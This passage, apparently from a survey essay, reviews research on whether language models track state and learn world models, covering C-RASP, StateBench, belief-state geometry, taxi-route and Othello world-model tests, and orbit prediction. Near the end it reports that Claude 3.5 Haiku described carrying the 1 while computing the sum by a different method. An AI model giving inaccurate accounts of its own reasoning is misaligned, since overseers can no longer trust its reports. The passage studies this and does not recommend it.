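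Their example is a pair of machines that look almost alike. The expression (ab+bbaa)* stands for every string made by joining copies of ab and bbaa, such as abbbaaab. The expression (ab+aabb)* does the same with ab and aabb. Each machine needs at most five states, plus one for strings that can no longer match.

A running count of a's minus b's shows why only one of them is in C-RASP. In (ab+bbaa)*, the block ab takes the count to 1 and back to 0, and the block bbaa takes it to −1, −2, −1 and 0. Only −1 is ambiguous, because it occurs once on the way down and once on the way up. A second tally distinguishes the two by subtracting the number of times the count has risen to −1 from the number of times it has fallen to −1. This tally is 1 on the way down and 0 on the way up, however long the string is.

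In (ab+aabb)*, the block ab again takes the count to 1 and 0, while aabb takes it to 1, 2, 1 and 0. A count of 1 is now ambiguous, because another a may follow a single a, but only b may follow aab. The same kind of tally doesn't help, because each ab raises the count to 1 but never lowers it to 1, so the tally grows with every ab in the string. When the count is 1, the letters allowed next depend on whether it has reached 2 since it was last 0, and C-RASP can't express that "since".

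Yang and colleagues trained small transformers to predict the machine's state after each letter in strings of up to 50 letters, then tested them on strings of up to 150. The models generalized to the longer strings for (ab+bbaa)*, but their accuracy broke down for (ab+aabb)*.

The same split appeared across 125 languages tested on strings of up to 500 letters. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect far beyond the training lengths for languages in C-RASP, but usually collapsed soon after 50 letters for the others. The pattern held with ten times as much training data, and also when models were trained on strings of up to 200 letters from 50 additional languages with deeper nesting.

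For each language, the researchers chose the model size and settings that did best on the longest strings. This makes the failures more convincing, since no setting they tried avoided them. The successes show that training can find a general rule, but they are weaker evidence of how often it will. Unlike most language models, these models received no information about position other than the order in which tokens arrive. Yang and colleagues say that a theory for models that do receive such information would look different.

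### Training directly on state tracking

StateBench, the benchmark in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy*, covers all four levels of state tracking and much longer sequences. Each problem gives starting values to between 2 and 16 variables and then updates them repeatedly. To make the levels comparable, *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* first generates a sequence that mixes swaps with overwrites, then replaces each swap with an increment, an overwrite or a constant. This changes the level but keeps the number of variables and the positions of the updates the same.

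The models had 275 million parameters. They were trained on sequences of 8 to 256 updates and tested on sequences of up to 64,000, which is 250 times the longest training sequence. Some of the transformers had no position signal, and others used rotary position embedding, a common method that encodes how far apart two tokens are.

| Design | Write once and overwrite | Self-increment | Swap |
|---|---|---|---|
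| Transformer, no position signal | Learned, but worse right after 256 updates | Does not extend reliably | Not fully learned even up to 256 |
| Transformer, rotary positions | Holds to roughly 2,500 updates | Does not extend reliably | Not fully learned even up to 256 |
| Gated DeltaNet, no sign changes | Accurate up to 64,000 | Accurate up to 64,000 | Learned, but worse right after 256 |
| Gated DeltaNet, sign changes allowed | Accurate up to 64,000 | Accurate up to 64,000 | Holds to roughly 2,500 updates |
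| Hybrids of attention and Gated DeltaNet | Nearly perfect up to 64,000 | Nearly perfect up to 64,000 | Extends further with sign changes than without |

A Gated DeltaNet with sign changes can in principle run every finite-state machine, but the trained ones stopped tracking swaps correctly after a few thousand updates. Swap sequences were also harder when more of their updates affected the final answer. Training first on sequences in which fewer updates affected the answer made almost no difference, apart from a slight benefit for transformers with rotary positions.

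These results only partly fit C-RASP. C-RASP covers every write-once task, but the StateBench transformers did not extend even those perfectly. The tasks had more variables than most of Yang and colleagues' languages needed, the tests were far longer, and the researchers did not tune a separate model for each task. So being in C-RASP seems a poor guarantee that a transformer will succeed on a task outside a carefully tuned experiment. Overwriting is outside C-RASP, yet transformers with rotary positions extended it about tenfold, which suggests that position signals change what a transformer can learn to extend.

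### Training on human text

The models above were trained on the task they were tested on. Pretraining on ordinary text gives a language model much less practice at it, because people seldom write down long series of swaps. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* tested two 7-billion-parameter base models, Olmo 3 and a hybrid version of it, along with smaller models trained on the same data. The models had to pick the correct final state from five options, so guessing would be right 20 percent of the time.

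Nearly all the models did well on write-once problems. The 7-billion-parameter models reached only about 90 percent on overwriting, and accuracy fell noticeably on inputs longer than the 8,000-token texts used for most of their training. Every model performed at chance on swaps, at every length.

That last result is striking because the hybrid's recurrent layers allow sign changes, and a hybrid of the same kind with one twenty-fifth as many parameters learned swaps when trained on them. The design could represent the rule, but learning to predict human text did not enable the model to apply it without training on swaps.

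Scores also depended heavily on wording. StateBench presents the same sequence of updates in six forms, including code, spreadsheet instructions, people moving between rooms, and "magic numbers" hidden in unrelated prose. The last imitates RULER, a popular test of long-context recall. Small models were almost perfect on write-once problems in the RULER form and close to chance on the same problems written as spreadsheet instructions. The larger models also extended to longer inputs in the RULER form. The scores given above for pretrained models are each model's best across the six forms, so they overstate how well the models do on a typical form.

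A rule about the underlying states would apply equally well to all six formats. A model has to read the updates before it can apply any rule, so some of the failures may come from misreading them. But the failures still show that a good score in one format is weak evidence of a general ability to track state.

### What the frontier results show

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* also tested four commercial models from September 2026: Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. These models had to write out the final state themselves. They did well on write-once and overwrite problems. On self-increments and swaps, their accuracy fell to chance at input lengths between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens, or several hundred to several thousand updates.

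The paper does not report how long the models could reason before answering, or whether they could run code. It calls them reasoning models, so they probably wrote some intermediate steps, but how many matters a lot. Writing out 16 variables after each of 1,000 updates takes at least 16,000 tokens, and a model with a lower token limit would have to take shortcuts. A model with a code interpreter could do the task easily with a short script. The result therefore shows that these models tracked the variables unreliably under the test conditions, but not whether the cause was the forward pass, the written reasoning or the limit on its length. It is also weak evidence about systems that can run programs.

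*LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) describes its conditions more clearly. It gave a slightly earlier group of models, including GPT 5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, inputs of 512,000 tokens and told them not to use code. The tasks involved the cup game, piles of coins that grow, shrink and change places, and the list of open orders in a simulated market. The models often did no better than simple baselines such as random guessing, although they were nearly perfect at recalling facts from texts of the same length.

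The reasoning models had 16,000 tokens for their reasoning, or one for every 32 tokens of input. That was too few to write down the arrangement of the cups after each swap, so the task tested whether a model could do most of the tracking internally, not whether it could track the cups step by step in writing. These models could not do most of it internally. Yen and colleagues found that reasoning models often used up their tokens without making much progress, or oversimplified the problem.

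### The algorithms inside trained models

Accuracy alone doesn't show how a model gets the right answers. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) examined the internal computations of transformers that had learned to track shuffles of three or five objects. Most were versions of Pythia, a family of small open language models, which they trained further on a million sequences of 100 shuffles to predict the arrangement after each shuffle.

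In *probing*, the researchers trained a simple classifier to read the arrangement from a model's internal numbers at each layer. Probing finds information that is present, whether or not the model uses it. In *patching*, they ran a model on a sequence and then on a copy with a different first shuffle, replacing some of the internal numbers in the second run with those from the first. If the second run then gave the first run's answer, those numbers had helped produce it.

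The length of the sequences that the trained models could handle grew roughly exponentially with depth, as one would expect if they merged neighbouring shuffles in rounds. A model that simulated the shuffles one at a time would get only a fixed number of steps further with each layer. Some models only merged shuffles, which Li and colleagues call the *associative* algorithm. Others used the *parity-associative* algorithm, first working out whether the total number of swaps was even or odd and then merging to find the rest. In these models, attention heads in the early layers picked out the odd shuffles, as a model must to find parity by counting.

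Li and colleagues found no sign of step-by-step simulation or of the constant-depth shortcut for three objects, although a transformer can express that shortcut. Their evidence is consistent with the two merging algorithms but does not prove that the models use them, since another mechanism might produce the same results.

Both kinds of model were accurate up to about the training length, after which their accuracy dropped steeply. Parity-associative models could track parity on longer sequences than they could track the full arrangement, and purely associative models generally stayed accurate at greater lengths than parity-associative ones. The algorithm a model learned depended partly on chance, since changing the order of the training examples could switch it. Pythia models pretrained on text usually became associative, while those that started from random weights usually became parity-associative.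 Learning to predict text therefore seems to have affected which algorithm the models later learned, even though the task contained no words.

*Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) examines what a transformer can still track once it has lost the exact state. In one experiment, small transformers tracked four objects through a sequence of random even rearrangements. There are 12 such rearrangements, and they fall into three classes of four. Each new rearrangement moves the result zero, one or two steps around the cycle of three classes, so a model can find the right class by adding up the steps, in any order. From the 17th rearrangement to the 100th, one transformer named the right class 99.96 percent of the time and the exact arrangement 24.98 percent of the time, because it was guessing evenly among the four arrangements in the class.

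With all the rearrangements of five objects, counting the inputs reveals only the parity of the final arrangement, which leaves 60 possibilities. When the transformers got the parity right, they found the exact arrangement about one time in 60, no better than guessing. Changing the order of the earlier inputs barely affected their predictions. In a separate experiment with four objects, a transformer trained for five million updates tracked only the first nine rearrangements exactly. Beyond the ninth, it usually got the parity right but little else.

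Li and colleagues' models did much better, tracking five objects correctly through about 100 shuffles. Depth may account for part of the gap, since merging 100 shuffles takes seven rounds. Zhang and Li's standard transformer had four layers, while the Pythia model had 12. Many of the Pythia models had also been pretrained.

Recurrent networks developed differently in Zhang and Li's experiments. They began with coarse classes but went on to finer ones, and most reached exact or nearly exact tracking. Six of them learned to track even permutations of five objects, a task where counting gives no information. Partway through training, each of these six networks distinguished 20 classes of three permutations each. In four of the six, the network's average internal state for each class lay close to a corner of a regular dodecahedron, and each new input acted like a rotation that moved the corners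 onto one another. When Zhang and Li copied the part of the memory that encoded the class from one run into another, the network's predictions followed the copied class through the next 50 inputs at least 90 percent of the time. These networks had built a literal state machine, with 20 states and a fixed rule for moving between them.

It is less clear what models do with ordinary language. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) reviews earlier studies which found that pretrained transformers can follow some changes to the things a text describes, and that training on code improves this significantly. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) traced such updates in four Gemma and Llama models to a small set of attention heads. This circuit makes up 3 to 10 percent of each model's components and nearly matches the full model's performance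 on the task. Li and colleagues left open whether the merging they observed also happens when a model reads a story or a program.

### Comparison with people

People would fail many of these tests too. Hardly anyone could follow a thousand cup swaps in their head, so most would use paper or write a program. A model can also write out its steps or write a program, so it would be unfair to compare a model's forward pass with a person who has these tools. Yen and colleagues say a human could solve all their state-tracking tasks perfectly with enough time, but they did not test any people, and their models had a strict limit on how much they could write.

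*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) tested twelve models, with and without tools, on puzzles that ask for a series of moves from one arrangement to another. The models solved 17 to 42 percent of the puzzles with written reasoning alone and 76 to 94 percent with tools. GPT-4o, one of the older models, solved 78 percent of puzzles that needed ten moves but only 34 percent of those that needed 30. The puzzles require finding the right moves as well as tracking the arrangement accurately, so the results don't measure tracking alone. Still, writing probably helped these models less than it would help a careful person, who can check each line against the one before.

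Running a program is adequate when someone can put the problem into code. Yen and colleagues ruled it out because many real tasks are too loosely structured for that. For instance, an assistant following a long negotiation has to track who has agreed to what, and no script can update that record without first interpreting every message.

Losing track of a thousand updates is no evidence that a system lacks human-like intelligence, because people lose track much sooner. But someone who understands the cup game at ten swaps also knows how to play it at a thousand, even if they would make mistakes. Many of the trained transformers had procedures that worked only near their training lengths, and the comparison with people doesn't answer that objection. This finding concerns what their layers compute in one pass, and a larger model with the same limitation might still be able to write a correct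 program for the game.

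## Whether accurate prediction requires the right internal states

Many of the transformers described above predicted accurately at the lengths used in training but failed to generalize to other lengths. This casts doubt on the common argument that a system can predict text well only if it has worked out what produced the text. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) quotes the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, who said that predicting the next token well "means that you understand the underlying reality" behind it. An exact version of the argument holds for a perfect predictor. Language models are imperfect, and much of the dispute is about how far the conclusion still holds when predictions contain a small amount of error.

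### What a perfect predictor must distinguish

Suppose a source prints a 0, then a 1, then the result of a coin flip (0 or 1), and repeats this forever. It has three hidden states, Zero, One and Random, named after what it will print next. Someone who starts reading partway through sees only the symbols. Their *belief state* is the set of probabilities they assign to the hidden states. Before they read anything, each probability is 1/3.

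Now they read a 1. The source can't have been in Zero, so it was either in One, which always prints a 1, or in Random, which prints a 1 half the time. These possibilities have weights of 1/3 and 1/6, which become 2/3 and 1/3 when scaled to add up to 1. Printing the symbol moved the source from One to Random or from Random to Zero, so the new belief state gives 2/3 to Random and 1/3 to Zero. Repeating the calculation for a 0 and then another 1 gives the rest of this table.

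| Symbols read | Zero | One | Random | Chance that the next symbol is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 101 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

In general, let the row vector η hold the current probabilities, and let the matrix T^(x) hold the chance of printing x while moving from each state to each other state. The new belief state is

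η′ = η T^(x) / (η T^(x) **1**)

where **1** is a column of ones, so that the division makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Three rows of the table give the same probability for the next symbol but differ on the one after it. After 101, the source flips its coin for the next symbol and then always prints a 0. After 10, the symbol after next is a 1 with probability 3/4. A system that treated these histories alike would give the right probability for the next symbol but the wrong one for the symbol after it. A predictor that is right at every position must therefore distinguish any two histories that give different probabilities for what follows.

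This requirement concerns what information is available to a predictor, not how the predictor stores it. A reader with the whole text in front of them could work out the state again at every step, and attention lets a transformer do something similar. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, explain that next-token training therefore doesn't guarantee that a transformer will compress the past into a belief state at each position. They add a second training goal, predicting the model's next internal state from its current one and the next token, and prove that a model that meets both goals perfectly must hold a belief state. From any internal state, one could read off the next token's probabilities, pick a token, compute the next internal state and repeat until the text ends, so the original state must contain everything in the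 earlier text that helps predict the rest.

### Belief states inside trained transformers

Small transformers seem to learn belief states even without the second goal. Shai and colleagues trained one on a source with three hidden states and three symbols. A belief about which state the source is in can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. They could compute in advance every point an ideal reader would reach, and for this source the points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

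They then fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers in the transformer's last layer to the ideal belief states, and it reproduced the fractal. A map fitted to a fifth of the inputs also worked on the rest. The pattern emerged gradually during training, and it disappeared when they shuffled which belief went with which text. This makes it unlikely that the fitting procedure alone created the pattern.

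Another of their sources prints two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next symbol. The distances between the transformer's internal states matched the distances between belief states closely (R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and the distances between next-symbol predictions much less closely (R² of 0.31). This means the transformer had kept information about symbols beyond the next one. The full pattern appeared only when the researchers combined all the layers, since the last layer can drop distinctions that don't affect the next symbol.

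*Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) finds that attention performs a restricted version of the Bayesian update in parallel rather than one symbol at a time. The learned beliefs can also be simpler than the ideal ones. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) trains transformers on a single stream of tokens that combines five hidden processes. Representing a joint belief about all five takes 242 dimensions, while separate beliefs take only 10 in total. The trained transformers used about 10, which loses no information when the processes are independent. When the processes were linked so that separate beliefs made predictions worse, the transformers still learned separate beliefs first and only slowly added the missing dimensions.

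These transformers learned from artificial symbols, and evidence from models trained on human text is more limited. *The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) tested a pretrained model, Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, on long lists of numbers drawn from a bell curve. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next number closely matched the bell curve. Its internal states for different averages lay along a smooth, curved line. When the average jumped from 300 to 700, the predictions soon centred on the new value but became much more spread out, and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. Moving the internal state along the curved line also changed the predicted average, which suggests that the model uses the state's position on the line to make its predictions.

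Lists of numbers are still far from ordinary prose, where nobody knows the true hidden variables. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) adds a known hidden variable to text that looks ordinary. While a language model wrote the text, a program pushed the model's internal state in one of eight unrelated directions. The directions were arranged in a ring, and about every 20 tokens the program switched to a neighbouring one. Jerpelea then trained a small transformer from scratch on about 100 million tokens of this text, without giving it any information about the directions.

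An ideal reader who knew the ring and the writer's exact probabilities would name the current direction correctly 76 percent of the time. A linear readout of the small transformer's internal states was right 58 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing. Most of this success came from recognising the direction in the recent text, since a control transformer reached 52 percent on the same documents after training on text whose directions jumped at random instead of following the ring. But the first transformer had also learned something about the ring. Of the 2,520 ways to arrange eight directions in a ring, the true arrangement was the best fit to the layout of the first transformer's internal states, but not to the control's.

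In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched for belief states in Gemma 2, a pretrained model with 9 billion parameters, without first planting any, and found 13 groups of internal features whose activity might encode a mixture of beliefs. In five of them, the mixture predicted upcoming tokens better than any single feature did, which was not true of three randomly assembled control groups. Only one of the five also scored high when Levinson changed the internal state and checked whether the text changed as expected. That group seemed to track whether a passage was in the first, second or third person, although the second-person part was unreliable. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary.

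### Why nearly exact prediction is different

In some domains, an ideal reader always knows the exact state. In a board game, for example, the moves so far determine the position of the pieces. A system that has learned the states and the rules for moving between them has a correct *world model* of the domain.

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves that perfect next-token prediction is enough to recover a finite-state machine. If the tokens a model treats as possible after every valid sequence are exactly the valid ones, the model can produce every valid sequence and no invalid one, because sequences are built one token at a time. But recovery here is defined by the model's output, so a lookup table like Block's would also achieve it.

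When prediction is imperfect, even the output can be far from correct. Vafa and colleagues use a variant of Connect-4 with seven columns and 1,000 rows. Two players take turns dropping discs until the board is full, and a move is valid if its column still has room. A model could give each column a probability of 1/7 on every turn, regardless of the earlier moves.

A column can hold from 0 to 1,000 discs, so it is full in one of 1,001 cases. The share of boards on which none of the seven columns is full is (1,000/1,001)^7, or about 99.3 percent. On those boards, any column the model picks is a valid move. The model therefore predicts valid next moves almost perfectly without any information about the board.

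The error is hard to detect because different boards usually allow the same next moves. Suppose two boards differ only in the first column, which has 3 discs on one board and 5 on the other. The column has room for 997 more discs on the first board and 995 on the second, so the shortest sequence valid on only one board drops 996 discs into it.

John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the 1950s that two histories lead to the same state of a machine, once redundant states have been merged, exactly when they allow the same continuations. If two histories lead to different states, some continuation is valid after only one of them, but it may be long, so a test that checks only the next token can miss it.

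Vafa and colleagues based two measures on this theorem. For *compression*, they take two histories that lead to the same state, sample continuations from the model after one, and check whether the model also accepts them after the other. The model accepts a continuation if it gives every token a probability above a threshold, usually 1 percent. The pair fails if the model rejects even one of 30 continuations.

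The *distinction* test takes two histories that lead to different states and examines the shortest continuations that distinguish them. Recall is the share of these continuations that the model also treats as distinguishing. Precision is the share of continuations the model treats as distinguishing that actually are. Because the Connect-4 model that ignores the board treats all histories alike, it passes every compression test but has zero recall.

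### The streets of Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied these measures to transformers trained on taxi routes. Each training example gave an origin, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "southwest". The street map had 4,580 intersections. There were three sets of routes: shortest paths, shortest paths on maps with distances altered to imitate traffic, and random walks. In the table, 1 is a perfect score, and the location column shows how often a probe could identify the current intersection from the model's last layer.

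| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Location | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The shortest-path model did very well by ordinary standards, producing the true shortest path for 97 percent of new pairs of places. But when the researchers replaced 1 percent of its turns with the legal turn to which it gave the lowest probability, the share of valid routes fell from 99 to 66 percent. With 10 percent replaced, the share fell to 6 percent. By contrast, the random-walk model still produced valid routes about half the time when 75 percent of its turns were replaced.

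The researchers also drew the street map implied by each model's routes. The random-walk model's map contained streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over other streets. A map drawn from correct routes, with random errors added at the model's error rate, was much more accurate. They concluded that the model was very far from recovering the true street map.

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the inside of a random-walk model and reached a different conclusion. For 99.6 percent of intersections, they could tell from the model's internal numbers, with at least 90 percent accuracy, whether the taxi was there. They also changed the encoded position to an intersection next to the destination. For 99.3 percent of the intersections they could test, the model then chose the turn that reached the destination from there in at least one test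 ride.

The model had also learned how intersections connect. When the researchers inserted an intersection into its internal state and supplied a turn, the signal for the correct next intersection grew the most for 77 percent of streets and was among the top five for 93 percent. The model tracked its location using its own record of recent positions rather than recomputing it from the full list of turns. A separate internal compass favoured turns toward the destination.

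The failures occurred because the model's representations of different intersections interfere with one another. The model has 1,600 numbers at each position in the text to represent about 4,500 intersections, so the representations overlap. Late in a ride that is still far from its destination, the signal for the current intersection weakens, and the signal for a wrong one can become stronger. These situations made up 0.1 percent of positions in rides like those used in training, but 5.4 percent in a version of the map-drawing test. Removing the interference cut the probability of an illegal turn by 63 to 90 percent, depending on the kind of failure.

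Beckmann and colleagues also checked 146 of the route pairs used to test compression. In every pair, the model had correctly placed both routes at the same intersection, yet 94 pairs failed the test. When the researchers kept the routes but moved the destination farther away, the compression score fell from 0.983 to 0.167. The score therefore depended heavily on how difficult the rest of the ride was.

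This is strong evidence that the random-walk model has a good map but sometimes loses track of its location. It still falls short of a state machine, which keeps no record of how it reached its current state, because an unusual route weakened the model's signal for its current location. The detailed analysis was of a model trained on random walks, so it doesn't by itself explain why the shortest-path models scored 0.10 or less.

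Changing the training objective may reduce the problem. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports better compression on the taxi benchmark when a model learns to predict several tokens at once.

### What games show about training data

In Othello, players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and capture their opponent's discs. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained transformers on lists of Othello moves and found that probes could read the state of the board from the transformers' internal numbers. Later researchers argued that the transformers used this information to choose moves. Others found that the same kind of model worked out the board using many narrow rules, which they called a bag of heuristics, rather than a single coherent method.

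Vafa and colleagues tested two of the original Othello models. The model trained on randomly generated legal games scored 0.98 on compression, and the one trained on championship games scored 0.00, although the two had scored similarly on standard tests. When the researchers replaced 10 percent of moves with random legal ones, the model trained on random games still produced valid games 97 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for the championship model. As with the taxi routes, random data gave better results, probably because it covers many more of the possible situations.

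Championship games also contain less information about the rules. Good players avoid bad moves as reliably as they avoid illegal ones, so a model that only predicts their moves gains little accuracy by distinguishing bad moves from illegal ones.

The compression test isn't quite a fair test of a model of human players, because it treats the board as the whole state when moves also depend on who is playing. An unusual opening may reveal that a player is weak, and a weak player may continue differently from a strong one in the same position. A perfect predictor of human games should therefore sometimes give different predictions for two histories that reach the same position. That could explain some of the compression failures, but not why the championship model made illegal moves after small disturbances.

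Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 chess models on various data and tested whether any was *sound*, meaning that it would always reply with a legal move. They played each model against an opponent that made only legal moves but chose the ones most likely to provoke an illegal reply. None of the models was sound. Soundness is an easier goal than recovering a machine completely, since a system can in theory produce only valid text without identifying the source.

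A model trained on 10 million random games made an illegal move in 17 percent of games when its opponent played the legal moves the model rated most likely, and in 97 percent of games against the hostile opponent. More data helped against the easier opponent, where a model trained on 500,000 random games made an illegal move in 42 percent of games.

But random data was not always better than human data. Against an opponent that played random legal moves, the model trained on 10 million random games made an illegal move in 67 percent of games, compared with 11 percent for a model trained on 16 million human games. This comparison may overstate the second model's advantage, because a model that imitates competent players can checkmate a random opponent quickly and has fewer chances to make an illegal move. Still, it is a reason to doubt that random data is better in general. Balogh and Jelasity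 also found that the board positions they could decode had no causal role in most models' choice of moves.

### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's forces

Johannes Kepler could predict the motion of the planets from the geometry of their orbits before Isaac Newton explained that motion with a law of force. Inspired by this history, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer that predicts orbits well has learned Newton's law in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. They trained it on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted orbits in new ones almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999.

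They then trained the model further on examples of the gravitational force on a planet. If the model already represented the quantities in Newton's law, a few examples should have been enough for it to apply the law to new orbits. Under Newton's law, the force between masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r is proportional to m₁m₂/r². The researchers used a program to search for the formula that best described the model's predictions on each of five samples of solar systems. The program found five different formulas, all of them wrong. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance.

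A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time. The comparison was somewhat uneven because the transformer could not infer a planet's mass from positions alone. The force depends on that mass, which has almost no effect on the planet's orbit around a much heavier star. The researchers partly compensated by supplying two force values from each test orbit. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, where the motion depends on both masses, and again got a wrong law.

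The same study suggests that models instead learn to group states that allow the same next moves. When the researchers trained an Othello model further to report the board, it often reported a wrong board that allowed the same legal moves as the true one. Beckmann and colleagues later found a related pattern in the taxi model, which had similar internal representations for intersections with the same legal turns. Next-token training rewards such groupings because confusing two states in a group seldom makes the next prediction worse. But the Othello models also kept some other information about the board. After further training to report which colour had more discs, a pretrained transformer was right 95.6 percent of the time, compared with 75.4 percent for one without the pretraining.

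*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure on orbits to three choices in the experiment's design. The original model had divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens, with nothing to indicate that neighbouring tokens stood for neighbouring places, and its representation of space was still distorted after training. Using continuous numbers fixed this, but small errors then built up as the model predicted further ahead. Adding random noise to the positions in the training data made the model better at correcting these errors.

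With these two changes, the transformer predicted orbits well but mostly as Kepler did. When it could use the last 100 positions, its internal numbers encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.998, and the force less well, at about 0.9. When it could use only the last two positions, the R² was about 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse.

Newton's laws explain why a short window has this effect. If positions r are recorded at short intervals Δt, the next one is approximately

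r_{t+1} ≈ 2r_t − r_{t−1} + a(Δt)²

where a is the acceleration due to gravity. The last two positions give the first two terms, so all that remains is to work out the acceleration, which is proportional to the force on the planet. With a hundred positions, a model can instead fit an ellipse and continue along it.

The reply shows that a standard transformer can learn to represent forces, but in an easier setting. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, the sun's gravity always had the same strength, so the force depended only on the planet's position. In the original study, the star's mass varied and could not be determined from two positions. A model that saw only two positions could therefore not have predicted the next one, even with perfect knowledge of physics.

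More importantly for the general argument, the Newtonian model predicted less accurately. The longer window gave smaller errors because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise. Pressure to predict these orbits accurately would therefore favour Kepler's method.

Both representations are also correct. If the strength of the sun's gravity is known, one can calculate a planet's ellipse from its position and velocity, and its velocity from its ellipse, position and direction of travel. The two descriptions contain the same information about the future, so requiring a perfect predictor to distinguish different futures doesn't favor either one. They lead to different predictions in situations missing from the training data. If a second large planet passes close by, for example, the old ellipse no longer describes the first planet's path, although Newton's law still applies.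 Anyone who claims that a model has the "right" internal states therefore has to specify which new situations the model should be able to handle.

### Tests on language models

The models above learned a single domain from scratch. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues also tested eight general language models, including GPT-4, on puzzles about three people in three seats. The statements "A is in seat 1" and "B is in seat 2" leave only one possible arrangement, which is the same one left by "B is in seat 2" and "C is in seat 3". A consistent solver should therefore accept the same further statements after either pair.

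GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the statements fixed the arrangement, but it scored only 0.21 on compression. The other models' compression scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.53. These figures sound worse than they are, because each test used five further statements, and one inconsistent judgement was enough to fail. If a model misjudges each statement independently with probability p, it gives different answers to the two versions with probability 2p(1 − p), and its expected score is

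(1 − 2p(1 − p))⁵

An error rate of 5 percent would reduce the score to about 0.61. GPT-4's score corresponds to an error rate of about 16 percent, which is high for such a small puzzle but compatible with a mostly correct, though unreliable, grasp of the arrangements.

All eight models are several generations old, and results from the same tests on current models are hard to find. In 2025, Vafa and colleagues ran a small version of the orbit experiment on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, the models received 450 positions and 10 values of the force, and had to predict the remaining forces. Most of their predictions were poor. But the models weren't told that the values were forces, and Newton's law was almost certainly in their training text. The experiment therefore tested whether they would recognise that the law applied, which is harder than knowing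 it.

A newer approach is to have a language model write down its world model. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) tests five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on turning descriptions of games and social situations into states, actions and transitions that a program can run. Researchers can then inspect the states and, for the games, compare them with a reference version. The comparison covers only the first three transitions from the starting state, so it can't detect differences that first appear later.

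## Whether models compute answers the way people do

A model can have accurate internal states and still reach its answers in a way that no person would. Correct answers don't reveal the difference, since the child and the calculator both answer 95. To find out, researchers can trace the computation inside a model, work out which computations its design allows, or look for situations in which a human process would give different results from a nonhuman one.

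### How one model adds 36 and 59

In *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku computes that sum. The model ran two calculations in parallel. One estimated the size of the answer, while the other used the 6 and the 9 to find that the last digit is 5. If the estimate puts the sum between 88 and 97, for example, only 95 fits. The child also adds 6 and 9, but then carries a 1 to the next column, whereas the model combines the last digit with the estimate. The helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark found in other models would suit this method, because position along a helix can represent a number's size and the angle around it can represent the last digit.

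When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described adding the columns and carrying the 1. According to Anthropic, the model learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, but had to find its own way of adding. It described the method a schoolchild would use but calculated the answer differently, so a model's description of its own working is weak evidence of how it reached an answer.

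The model and people differ less than they seem to. To add 36 and 59, many adults would add 36 and 60 and take away 1, and estimating an answer and checking its last digit are both familiar tricks. Anthropic traced only a single forward pass, and a model that writes out the columns and the carried 1 before it answers may well follow the schoolbook method in its text.

### Klein's argument from masked attention

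In *What do Language Models Model?* (2025), the philosopher Colin Klein argues that the difference is general, at least for simple language models. He argues that a model that writes well has captured the corpus, the body of text people produced, rather than the capacities they used to write it.

Klein's argument is about *format*, meaning how a system arranges information for use in a computation. A set of words has no order, a list adds order, and a tree adds more structure because it can group words into phrases and phrases into larger phrases. In "The dog that chased the cats is tired", a tree connects "is" to "dog", although "cats" is closer. Klein calls sets sublinear, lists linear and trees supralinear. He accepts from cognitive science, including Chomsky's argument about nesting, that human language use needs a supralinear format.

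Most language models use *masked* attention, in which each position can draw on earlier positions but not later ones. Adding "they get a bad" after "When lions eat humans" therefore leaves the numbers at the first four positions practically the same in every layer. Klein calls this property substring invariance.

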